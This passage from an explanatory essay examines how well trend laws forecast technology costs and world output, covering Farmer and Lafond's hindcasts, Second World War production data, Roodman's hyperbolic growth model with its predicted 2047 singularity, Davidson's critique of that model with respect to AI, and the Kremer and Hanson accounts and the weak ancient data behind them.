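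Wright's law did best, but its errors grew only slightly more slowly than those of Moore's law, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's law was clearly worse at short horizons, and a combination of Goddard's and Wright's laws was worse at long ones. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing how predictable a product's costs are than from choosing the better law.

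Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcasts also gave it the production that later occurred, which no real forecaster would know. A forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the small gain in accuracy. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. When a technology's progress slowed unexpectedly, both laws usually failed to predict it.

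These regressions treat each year's departure from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used a version of Moore's law in which shocks carry over: each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant trend plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², and the forecaster estimates the trend from n yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is

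σ²·(τ + τ²/n)

apart from a correction for small samples. The first term comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. Farmer and Lafond mostly used n = 5, to get as many forecasts as possible from short records. By the formula, a typical error is then about 5.5 yearly shocks after ten years and 10 after twenty. With 33 yearly changes, it would be under 6 after twenty years.

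Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and found 8,212 possible hindcasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what it gives for independent shocks. They therefore allowed one year's shock to continue partly into the next, and chose the strength of this effect to match the observed errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave a much weaker effect, which their tests rejected. The model therefore succeeded in predicting how errors grow with the horizon, but its fit to their overall size is partly a result of tuning.

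The thousands of hindcasts also overlap heavily, and long records produce far more of them than short ones. The 38-year record for transistors produces 528, while a typical 13-year record for a chemical produces 28. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond ran the same hindcasts on simulated sets of records with the same lengths, to see how much the results could vary by chance. They also found that giving each technology equal weight made little difference.

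Their selection of technologies is harder to correct for. They judged whether a technology was improving from its whole record, including the years they then forecast. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, but a forecaster in the 1970s would not have known to leave it out. The hindcasts therefore test the method only on technologies that turned out to improve. Even for these, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

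With 53 records, Farmer and Lafond could check their error margins as well as their forecasts. If a method gives many products a 5% chance of ending above some price, about one in twenty should do so. The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 population paper had no such check. Pooling requires all the technologies to follow the same kind of random process, with different trends and volatilities, and it provides little evidence about horizons longer than the records. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over longer spans have found superexponential improvement, so Moore's law may be only an approximation that works for 50 years or less.

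### The Second World War as an experiment

If production grows exponentially in nearly all ordinary hindcasts, running more of them cannot show what a subsidy would do. To tell the two laws apart, researchers need cases where production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in the Second World War comes close to meeting this condition. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders followed the needs of the battlefield. A review board for the War Department wrote in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Output later levelled off and fell.

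Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at about 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. This counts against Goddard's law, under which a fall in yearly output should have raised costs. It doesn't decide between Moore's law and Wright's law, because time and cumulative production were both increasing, but Lafond and colleagues could compare many products whose output rose and fell at different times.

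Their main equation explains the change in the logarithm of cost by a constant, which represents time, and the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. They estimated it on three datasets. The first contains monthly labour requirements for aircraft, ships and vehicles, partly from Ford's archives. The second pairs production records with an early and a late unit cost for each product, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for the branches of the War Department.

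| Data | Number of series | Cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10, of which 7 in the main estimate | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. In the example with costs falling at 10% a year, an equal split would put the cost after ten years at 48% of today's if yearly output is frozen, and at 29% if output grows faster. A subsidy would therefore lower costs, but by less than Wright's law alone implies.

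The evidence for this split is strongest for labour requirements, where adding a time trend hardly changed the estimated effect of experience. But those data come overwhelmingly from aircraft, and labour is only one part of cost. New machinery can reduce labour hours without reducing the product's total cost as much. The contract prices provide much weaker support. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out their main estimate. The unit-cost data contain only two figures for each product.

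The results also depend on how much producers had made before the war, since a large stock of experience takes longer to double than a small one. Lafond and colleagues estimated prewar production from historical statistics and, for some categories, assumed a figure. Other assumptions often gave time a larger role, but only implausible ones could raise its share above about 70%.

The meaning of "time" in these results is debatable. The time trend includes every improvement that does not follow a product's own cumulative output, such as those from federal research, new factories and methods borrowed from other industries. The war effort paid for much of this, so part of the share credited to time may also be an effect of demand across the whole economy instead of demand for one product. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war production to their equation and found no consistent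 effect. They also cannot use their data to separate learning on the factory floor from research that grew along with production.

Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, unlike makers of solar panels and batteries, whose designs have changed many times. The effect of experience also varied widely between products. The study shows that raising production can lower costs, but anyone planning a subsidy today would still need evidence about the particular technology.

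### Forecasts for solar power and batteries

Energy forecasts provide a more recent test. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared cost projections for solar power, wind power and batteries from 40 studies with actual costs, and found that the projections had generally been too high. According to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), the studies contained 150 long-term scenarios, about half of the projections for 2050 were already level with current prices, and some put the capital cost of large solar plants 30% higher in 2050 than it is now.

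This record is evidence against cautious assumptions about three technologies that improved quickly. Experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The record does not favour either law, because solar production increased as time passed.

Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A straight line between these points on a logarithmic scale gives about 3.5 cents for 2025. They put the cost for industrial-scale plants at about two-thirds of the household figure, which would be about 2.3 cents in 2025. The actual global average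 that year was 4.4 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*. That is about 3 cents in 2009 dollars, because consumer prices in the United States have risen by about half since then.

The forecast was therefore somewhat optimistic. The outcome was well within its range, but that range was wide enough to include very different outcomes. The average did not fall between 2024 and 2025, because cheaper equipment was offset by slightly lower output per unit of capacity and a higher cost of capital, which neither law covers.

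Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how uncertain a forecast can be even with a long record. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Continuing that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, but their 95% range is roughly 2 cents to $1.20, and they gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. One year's change is therefore weak evidence about a trend. According to BloombergNEF figures reported by Saur Energy, the benchmark cost of four-hour battery storage fell by 27% in 2025, while that of a typical fixed-axis solar farm rose by 6%. If solar farm costs were as volatile as panel prices, a 6% rise would be only about one standard deviation from a 10% annual decline.

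Forecasters who use Wright's law must also forecast production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, expects the price of putting a kilogram into orbit to fall from about $3,800 now to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Its central scenario assumes that payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, the average from 2010 to 2025. At a constant growth rate, Wright's law again becomes an exponential in time, so the forecast price falls by about 16% a year. The study chose to start the average in 2010 because a statistical test suggested that costs had begun to fall faster with experience around then. Because future payload growth is unknown, it also tried averages over 10 and 30 years.

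## World output since 10,000 BCE and a predicted explosion in 2047

Roodman had only one world economy to study, whereas Farmer and Lafond could run hindcasts on many technologies. He considered fitting Eurasia, Africa and the Americas separately for the centuries before 1500, which would have given him independent tests. But Eurasia dominates the world total, and the estimates for the other regions are too few and too uncertain. He therefore fitted a single series of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

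The series begins in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on a subsistence income of $400 a year each, for a total of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. All amounts are in 1990 dollars. Roodman fitted the hyperbolic equation to this series, allowing for random shocks. In the fitted model, the median year in which GWP reaches infinity is 2047. He finished the technical paper in June 2020, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. He also explained the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

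### Putting chance inside the equation

Earlier researchers mostly fitted such equations by least squares. The economist Michael Kremer, for example, used the method in 1993 to estimate a scale effect of 1.22 for world population up to 1960. To let shocks carry over into later growth, Roodman replaced least squares with a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random push at every instant:

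dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP and B is the scale effect, as before. The parameter s measures how effectively society reinvests its output in the sources of further output, such as knowledge, tools and people. If δ is negative, it is the rate at which those sources wear away. In the last term, σ sets the size of the shocks, and dW is a step in a continuous random walk whose variance over any period equals the length of the period. Because the equation describes growth at every instant, the same four parameters give probabilities for growth over the 5,000 years between the first two observations and over the nine years between the last two.

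A shock to output changes growth from then on, because the growth rate depends on the level of output. If a plague halves output, the growth rate falls by about a third (0.5^0.55 is 0.68), and the time left until the singularity lengthens by almost half. With Roodman's fitted values, and ignoring depreciation, a halving in 10,000 BCE postpones the explosion by about 4,400 years, while the same halving in 2019 postpones it by about 12 years. Early luck can therefore shift the date by thousands of years. When Roodman simulated twenty histories from the same starting point, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

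The substitution x = Y^(−B) makes the equation easier to work with. Without shocks or depreciation, x falls by s·B every year, and output becomes infinite when x reaches zero. With shocks and depreciation, x follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951 and that economists later used in finance. Its probabilities have exact formulas, so Roodman could find the parameters that make the observed history most likely without simulating millions of alternatives.

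The formulas work only if the shocks take the form shown in the equation, which ties their size to the level of output. With the fitted values, the standard deviation of one year's growth, σ·Y^(B/2), is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and ten percentage points in 2019. But actual growth in Roodman's yearly data has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. He acknowledges that the fixed form may misestimate how random economic history has been, and it plainly does for recent decades.

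To compare the two methods, he generated 10,000 artificial histories from his fitted equation and estimated B from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with least squares. As he points out, theory guaranteed that his method would be more precise here, because the artificial data came from his own model. The comparison shows how much precision his method adds if the model is right, but it isn't evidence that the model is right.

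### The estimate and the date

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations, with one per decade after 1950 and a final one for 2019. It gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. It puts depreciation at about 0.003% a year, with a standard error almost four times as large, so the true rate could well be zero. Such a low rate makes no sense for buildings or machines, but Roodman thinks it could be right if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

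A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth in favour of this model, which is unsurprising because growth rose from far below 0.1% a year to several per cent over the period. The test does not compare this model with one in which hyperbolic growth has already begun to level off.

Starting from GWP in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, so Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range describes how precisely the data determine the median and leaves out the randomness of history after 2019. His formulas imply that even if the four parameters were known exactly, there would be about a 10% chance that the explosion would come before 2039 or after 2059. Both calculations assume that the equation is right.

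Under the model, the probability that GWP never explodes is about 10^(−69). This number depends almost entirely on which futures the equation allows. Growth cannot settle at a steady rate or taper off, so output must eventually explode or decay. The dividing line is at about $69 million a year, where reinvestment just offsets depreciation, and this is less than a twentieth of GWP in 10,000 BCE. To avoid an explosion, the world economy would have to shrink roughly a millionfold through accumulated bad luck. A forecaster who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the equation will stop holding should put the probability of no explosion at around 1% rather than 10^(−69).

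Roodman also ran 10,000 simulations forward from 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the simulations' 40th and 60th percentiles. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but adds that this is worth little by itself. The fit is good, but he had chosen the parameters to match that same history. The simulated takeoff dates also vary widely, with a median of 1527 and a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

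### How other data move the date

Roodman repeated the estimate with different data. The last column of the table shows the growth rate that each fitted equation implies at the 2019 level, calculated from his parameters where he published them.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Growth implied for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GWP from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred)** | 0.55 | 2047 | 7.1% |
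| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.4% |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 8.5% |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.9% |
| Preferred data, early figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 | – |
| Preferred data, early figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 | – |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | – |
| De Long's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | – |
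| World population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 | 1.2% |

To test the effect of errors in the ancient figures, Roodman cut the earliest values by 63%, or multiplied them by 2.7, and made progressively smaller changes toward the present. The median predicted date moved by only three or four years. The economist Brad De Long's series, which uses a different method to estimate incomes before modern records, gives a date nine years earlier than Roodman's data for the same period.

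Using one observation per year after 1950, instead of one per decade, has a larger effect, delaying the median predicted date from 2047 to 2073. Roodman's model assumes that future growth depends only on the present level of output, but real economies often recover after a slump and slow down after a boom. In yearly data, these short cycles make high output appear to hold growth back, which lowers the estimate of B. This is a reasonable argument for using decade data, though Roodman describes his preference as mild. The yearly fits also fail his main test of fit. The decade fits pass, but he warns that this may be only because they have fewer observations.

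The choice of data affects the predicted date so much because it changes g, the equation's growth rate for the present, and the time left until the singularity is roughly 1/(B·g). The two GWP fits with 2019 growth below 5% give the latest dates. Actual growth that year was 2.9%, lower than in any of the four fits.

Extending the series back a million years changes the account of the past more than the forecast. In the version with yearly modern data, a history that starts from GWP in 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off. Only one of Roodman's 99 simulations took off. He offers two explanations. Takeoff may have been improbable, and people can study the question only because it happened. Or the model may be missing something important, such as the origin of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which changed how ideas spread. The second is easier to believe, because the same equation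 makes takeoff almost certain when the data start in 10,000 BCE, and it is one of his reasons for preferring the shorter series.

The fit that ends in 2000 provides an informal check on the forecast. It put the explosion 31 years ahead, and the fit that ends in 2019 puts it 28 years ahead, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

For population, the scale effect is about the same as for GWP, but the slowdown in births since the 1960s pushes the median predicted explosion date to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman considers his equation less suitable for population because it leaves out the economy that supports people. The equation does worse with income per person. When Roodman fits it to average world income, or to income in France as a stand-in for the richest economies, its median path from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

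### The industrial revolution and the decades since 1960

A hindcast shows most clearly where the model fails. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, Roodman fitted the equation only to earlier observations, simulated 10,000 paths to that date, and recorded the percentile at which actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one would not help predict the next.

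Instead, high and low ranks come in runs. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for each year included the growth up to the observation before it. If the model were correct, the probability of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Since 1960 the ranks have been low, and Roodman singles out the four observations from 1990 onward. A fit to the whole record has the same problem, with ranks that climb from 1820 to 1913 and then drop with every observation from 1960.

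To illustrate the pattern, this table compares the growth rate the preferred equation gives for GWP at the start of each period with average growth during that period. Both are calculated from Roodman's figures.

| Period | Growth from the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
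| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

GWP grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. Under the equation, that should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell. As with world population after 1960, the total still looked consistent with the curve long after its growth rate had dropped below the predicted rate, because decades of unusually fast growth had put GWP well above the curve.

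The model's oversized shocks make this failure look milder than it is. Under the fitted values, shocks between 2010 and 2019 could easily have moved GWP by 30%, so the shortfall in those years was only about one standard deviation. But random shocks that large would also have made growth vary widely from year to year. Instead, growth stayed fairly steady at about half the predicted rate, which suggests that the equation has the wrong rate for modern conditions.

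A possible defence is that official statistics understate growth because they struggle to value new and better products. De Long allowed for this by adding an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, but that raises growth by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the recent gap. Roodman made no such adjustment, because product quality and variety also improved before 1800 and he had no way to measure by how much.

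### Starting from actual growth

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, examined the model while studying whether AI could speed up the economy. His report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as GWP growing by more than 30% a year. According to his summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the economy would then double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900. In Roodman's model, the median date for reaching 30% growth is 2043.

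Davidson objects to the forecast's starting point. The model's median growth rate for 2020 is about 7%, although the data include GWP up to 2019. World growth had averaged about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and growth in the richest economies had recently been about 2%. The model predicts growth from the level of GWP and does not separately account for recent growth rates. Because GWP is far higher than at any earlier time, the model predicts higher growth too.

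The gap matters more than it seems to, because hyperbolic growth spends most of its time at low rates. The time it takes the growth rate to rise from g to G is (1/B)·(1/g − 1/G). With B = 0.55, the rise from 2% to 7% takes 65 years and the rise from 7% to 24% takes 18, though each requires about 1.8 doublings of the growth rate. Because the model starts at 7%, it leaves out those 65 years of slower growth.

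Davidson reran the model with lower starting rates. The table sets his median dates beside those from the formula.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to reach 30%, by the formula | Date by the formula | Median date in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | about 2110 or later |

The formula gives somewhat earlier dates because it leaves out the shocks. Volatility slows typical growth. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves output 1% lower. Still, the formula accounts for most of the delay. For the 2% case, Davidson multiplied the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, which gave 2110. Another correction method gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

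For a model of world output, 3.5% is the fairer starting rate because it is the growth rate of world output. The argument for 2% is that world growth comes partly from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which cannot go on forever. Davidson does not claim that either correction improves the model. The recent period may have been unusually slow, in which case starting from its growth rate would overcorrect. But he gives the adjusted dates more weight than the original ones, even when he considers only the growth record and not theory.

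The adjustment leaves the scale effect at 0.55, which still implies that growth will accelerate as GWP rises. World growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, which is a reason to question the 0.55 exponent as well as the starting rate. Changing the starting rate cannot show whether the acceleration will resume.

### What an infinity in a fitted model means

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He agrees with Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, an equation that reaches infinity has been applied beyond the conditions it describes, and a factor that could safely be left out before has become important.

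He suggests three such omissions. One is the time it takes to develop and adopt inventions. The equation treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that spread instantly, which may be a good enough approximation when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. With delays, output could never reach infinity, though it could still become enormous. Another omission is choice. The equation fixes the rates at which people reinvest, but people facing drastic change would save, consume and invest differently.

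The last is the physical world. Economic activity depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and it uses up natural resources. Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, population and skills, then added a stock of resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as output grows. The additional resources brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but the takeoff then exhausted them and output collapsed to zero. He does not offer this as a forecast, partly because the simulated people never change their behaviour. He argues that a model of accelerating growth can reproduce an explosive past without predicting an infinite future, so the fact that some of these models predict infinite output is not enough reason to reject them all.

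Roodman concludes that the predicted infinity is a sign of instability. When an economy grows faster as it gets larger, small differences compound, and output tends to diverge from any steady path. It might surge, crash, or do one after the other.

World population supports only part of this interpretation, because it shows that an equation with a singularity can fail without any upheaval. The 1960 equation did foreshadow a change of regime, but the change was a gradual fall in birth rates that began more than half a century before the predicted singularity. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

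Roodman argues that the projection should still be taken seriously, using a distinction by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Someone taking an inside view reasons from the details of the case at hand, while someone taking an outside view considers how often similar things have happened before. On the inside view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing, income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and catch-up growth in poorer countries should fade. But someone reasoning in the same way before the agricultural or industrial revolution would have failed to predict it. Some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and Roodman sees no way to be sure that the present one is different.

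He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. If an economy doubles its labour, capital and skills, its output should double. If its technology doubles too, output quadruples. Reinvesting the same share of this larger output then adds four times as much to every input, including technology, as before. This triples each input and multiplies output by nine. Growth speeds up because ideas, unlike machines, can be used by everyone at once. In many standard models, growth is steady only because the modeller assumes that technology or population grows at a constant rate.

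This is a good argument against treating 2% or 3% growth as a law of nature, but much weaker support for an explosion in 2047. Roodman's outside view relies on one history with perhaps two great accelerations, which are among the events his equation fits worst. He says an outside view is meant to challenge the inside view, not replace it.

Davidson accepts that the model shows a dramatic acceleration is possible, but gives its dates little weight because anyone relying on it over the past few decades would have kept expecting explosive growth too soon. He traces the error to the claim above that extra output produces more of every input, including people. He thinks the demographic transition broke the loop around 1880, so that more output no longer led to more people, and through them to more ideas and still more output. Theories in which steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers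 fit the period since then better.

Roodman's fitted equation contains only GWP, so it makes no explicit assumption about population. His model with several inputs can also explode while population stays constant. But Davidson points out that this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with a century in which growth did not accelerate.

Advanced AI could restore the loop if more output could pay for more machines that do the work of researchers. Some people have tried to use the model to predict when advanced AI will arrive, reasoning that the model predicts 30% growth around the 2040s and that only AI could cause it, so AI must arrive by then. Davidson regards this as circular. The fitted equation assumes that the loop is already working, so it cannot show when AI will restore it. The new loop might also run at a different speed, because the scale effect of 0.55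 comes from thousands of years in which people had to be born, fed and taught, whereas a computer program can be copied.

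## Steady acceleration or a few separate jumps?

The long runs of high and low ranks in Roodman's hindcast raise the possibility that the world economy sped up in bursts rather than along a single hyperbola. Economists had developed both readings before him. Michael Kremer proposed that one process has been making growth faster since the Stone Age, and that the Industrial Revolution continued it. Robin Hanson proposed that growth was exponential for very long periods and jumped to a higher rate only two or three times. Both accept that growth is far faster today than in antiquity, but they disagree about the millennia in between, where the data are worst.

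### One process since the Stone Age

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed an economic theory to explain the 1960 population equation. In the model, output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1 because land is limited. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as p rises. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until income drops to the level at which births and deaths balance. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

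He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast, at a rate q·p, where q is research productivity per person. Together the two assumptions give

(dp/dt)/p = q·p/(1−α)

which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 growth rates from 1 million BCE to 1990. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). When he let the exponent vary, it ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He advised caution about these estimates because the likelihood was nearly flat, meaning that quite different exponents fitted almost equally well.

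He also ran a test that did not use the long population series. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The four regions still inhabited would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

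This is decent evidence that larger populations invent more, but it does little to establish the exact equation. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a growth coefficient about six times the one from his regression, and the model then gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre instead of the estimated 0.36. A link between population and invention is also compatible with jumps, if a faster kind of growth becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

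### A sequence of exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised during 2000, fitted world output instead of population. He used 54 estimates covering two million years, mostly from De Long's series. In the May 2000 version he tried two equations. The simpler one adds up exponentials with different growth rates. The slowest dominates at first, and each faster one takes over when it has grown large enough. The other combines successive exponentials x and y as

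(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch from one mode to the next more abrupt, and an a near zero spreads it over a long time. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He took this to mean that farming replaced hunting by competing for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

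The table gives his doubling times and the date when each mode became the largest. The last row shows what the next mode's doubling time would be if growth sped up by as much as it did in one of the earlier transitions.

| Mode | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years (2 million BCE) | 224,000 years (2 million BCE) |
| Farming | 860 years (4700 BCE) | 909 years (4856 BCE) |
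| Unnamed | 58 years (1730) | – |
| Industry | 15 years (1903) | 6.3 years (2020) |
| Next mode | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The equations have the same number of free parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. But their forecasts for the next mode range from under two weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the CES version, partly because he could not interpret the 58-year mode, which seemed only to smooth the Industrial Revolution.

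Hanson's projection is also based on very few transitions. The CES version contains two, and he obtained a third by treating the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years as an earlier mode, although he conceded that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. To estimate the date of the next transition, he calculated when output would have doubled as many times under industry as it had under an earlier mode. The CES version gave 1976 and 1996, both already past, or 2072 using brain growth. The sum of exponentials gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 using brain growth. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

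In Hanson's hindcast, which used only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. For more recent years, the CES version predicts too much growth. Around the date when two modes are equal in size, it makes the economy grow at roughly the average of their rates, which comes to about 5.5% a year in 2020. Actual growth averaged 3.6% in the 2010s, and adding the 0.7 points that De Long allowed for new and better products would raise that only to 4.3%. The modern slowdown is therefore a problem for Hanson's curve as well as for Roodman's.

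### Figures passed from one study to the next

Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined how much is known about growth before the industrial era. It found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend, mainly because most of the early figures are unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

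Kremer took his figures for that period from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and many others have used it too. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a survey of the available datasets, notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all his estimates before 1500. De Long (1998) used Kremer's population figures, Hanson used De Long's output figures, and Roodman's series starts with the same 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, so studies based on these series do not confirm one another when they agree.

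De Long had no income figures for most of history, so he estimated output from population by assuming a link between population growth and income. Hanson explains that De Long used a linear relation between population growth and income per person that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. This formula raises estimated income whenever population growth speeds up, so output in his series accelerates more than population does, regardless of what happened to actual incomes.

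This makes some tests circular. Suppose a historian has no population count for 5000 BCE and fills the gap by assuming that farming set off a surge in population, which then levelled off. Anyone who later fits a curve to data that include this estimate will find evidence of a surge. The fit may be excellent, but it measures how well the curve matches the historian's theory. A better statistical method cannot fix this, because the data never included an actual count for that date.

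Kremer warned of "an implicit model in the minds of those who constructed the data". He argued that this model worked against his hyperbola, because McEvedy and Jones seemed to imagine population rising after great inventions and then levelling off until the next ones. Filling any gaps with exponential curves would also have weakened the hyperbolic fit. This is a fair defence of his result, but a series built on that rise-and-plateau pattern would favour Hanson's modes, so neither side can safely use it against the other.

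The earliest part of Hanson's curve is even more fragile. He replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The anthropologists whose study he used had concluded from genetic evidence that they could not reject exponential growth over the period. Hanson's hunting mode therefore rests on three points, these two and the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, and smooth curves of many shapes could pass near all of them.

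The best-known early jump has the same weakness. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that De Long's data look like continuous acceleration until the 20th century. Yet when AI Impacts searched for sudden speed-ups, it found that world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. In Kremer's table, population also doubles over that thousand years, from 7 million to 14 million. Those dates fall well inside the period for which Garfinkel traced the figures to one paragraph.

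### An error of half in the population of 1 CE

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented at length on Garfinkel's post, agreed that errors in the ancient data could easily swamp the trend. He noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for 1 CE would erase the apparent speed-up after that year. The table shows the calculation, using Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The last column gives the scale effect of the one hyperbolic curve that passes through all three populations.

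| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (Kremer's figure ÷ 1.5) | 2,070 years | 790 years | 0.39 |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years | 0.20 |
| 255 million (Kremer's figure × 1.5) | 1,670 years | 2,030 years | −0.09 |

An error of 36% in Kremer's population figure for 1 CE is enough to remove the acceleration. If the true population was 1.5 times his figure, growth slowed over the next fifteen centuries. An error in the middle of a series distorts growth on both sides of it, because a figure for 1 CE that is too low makes earlier growth look slower and later growth look faster.

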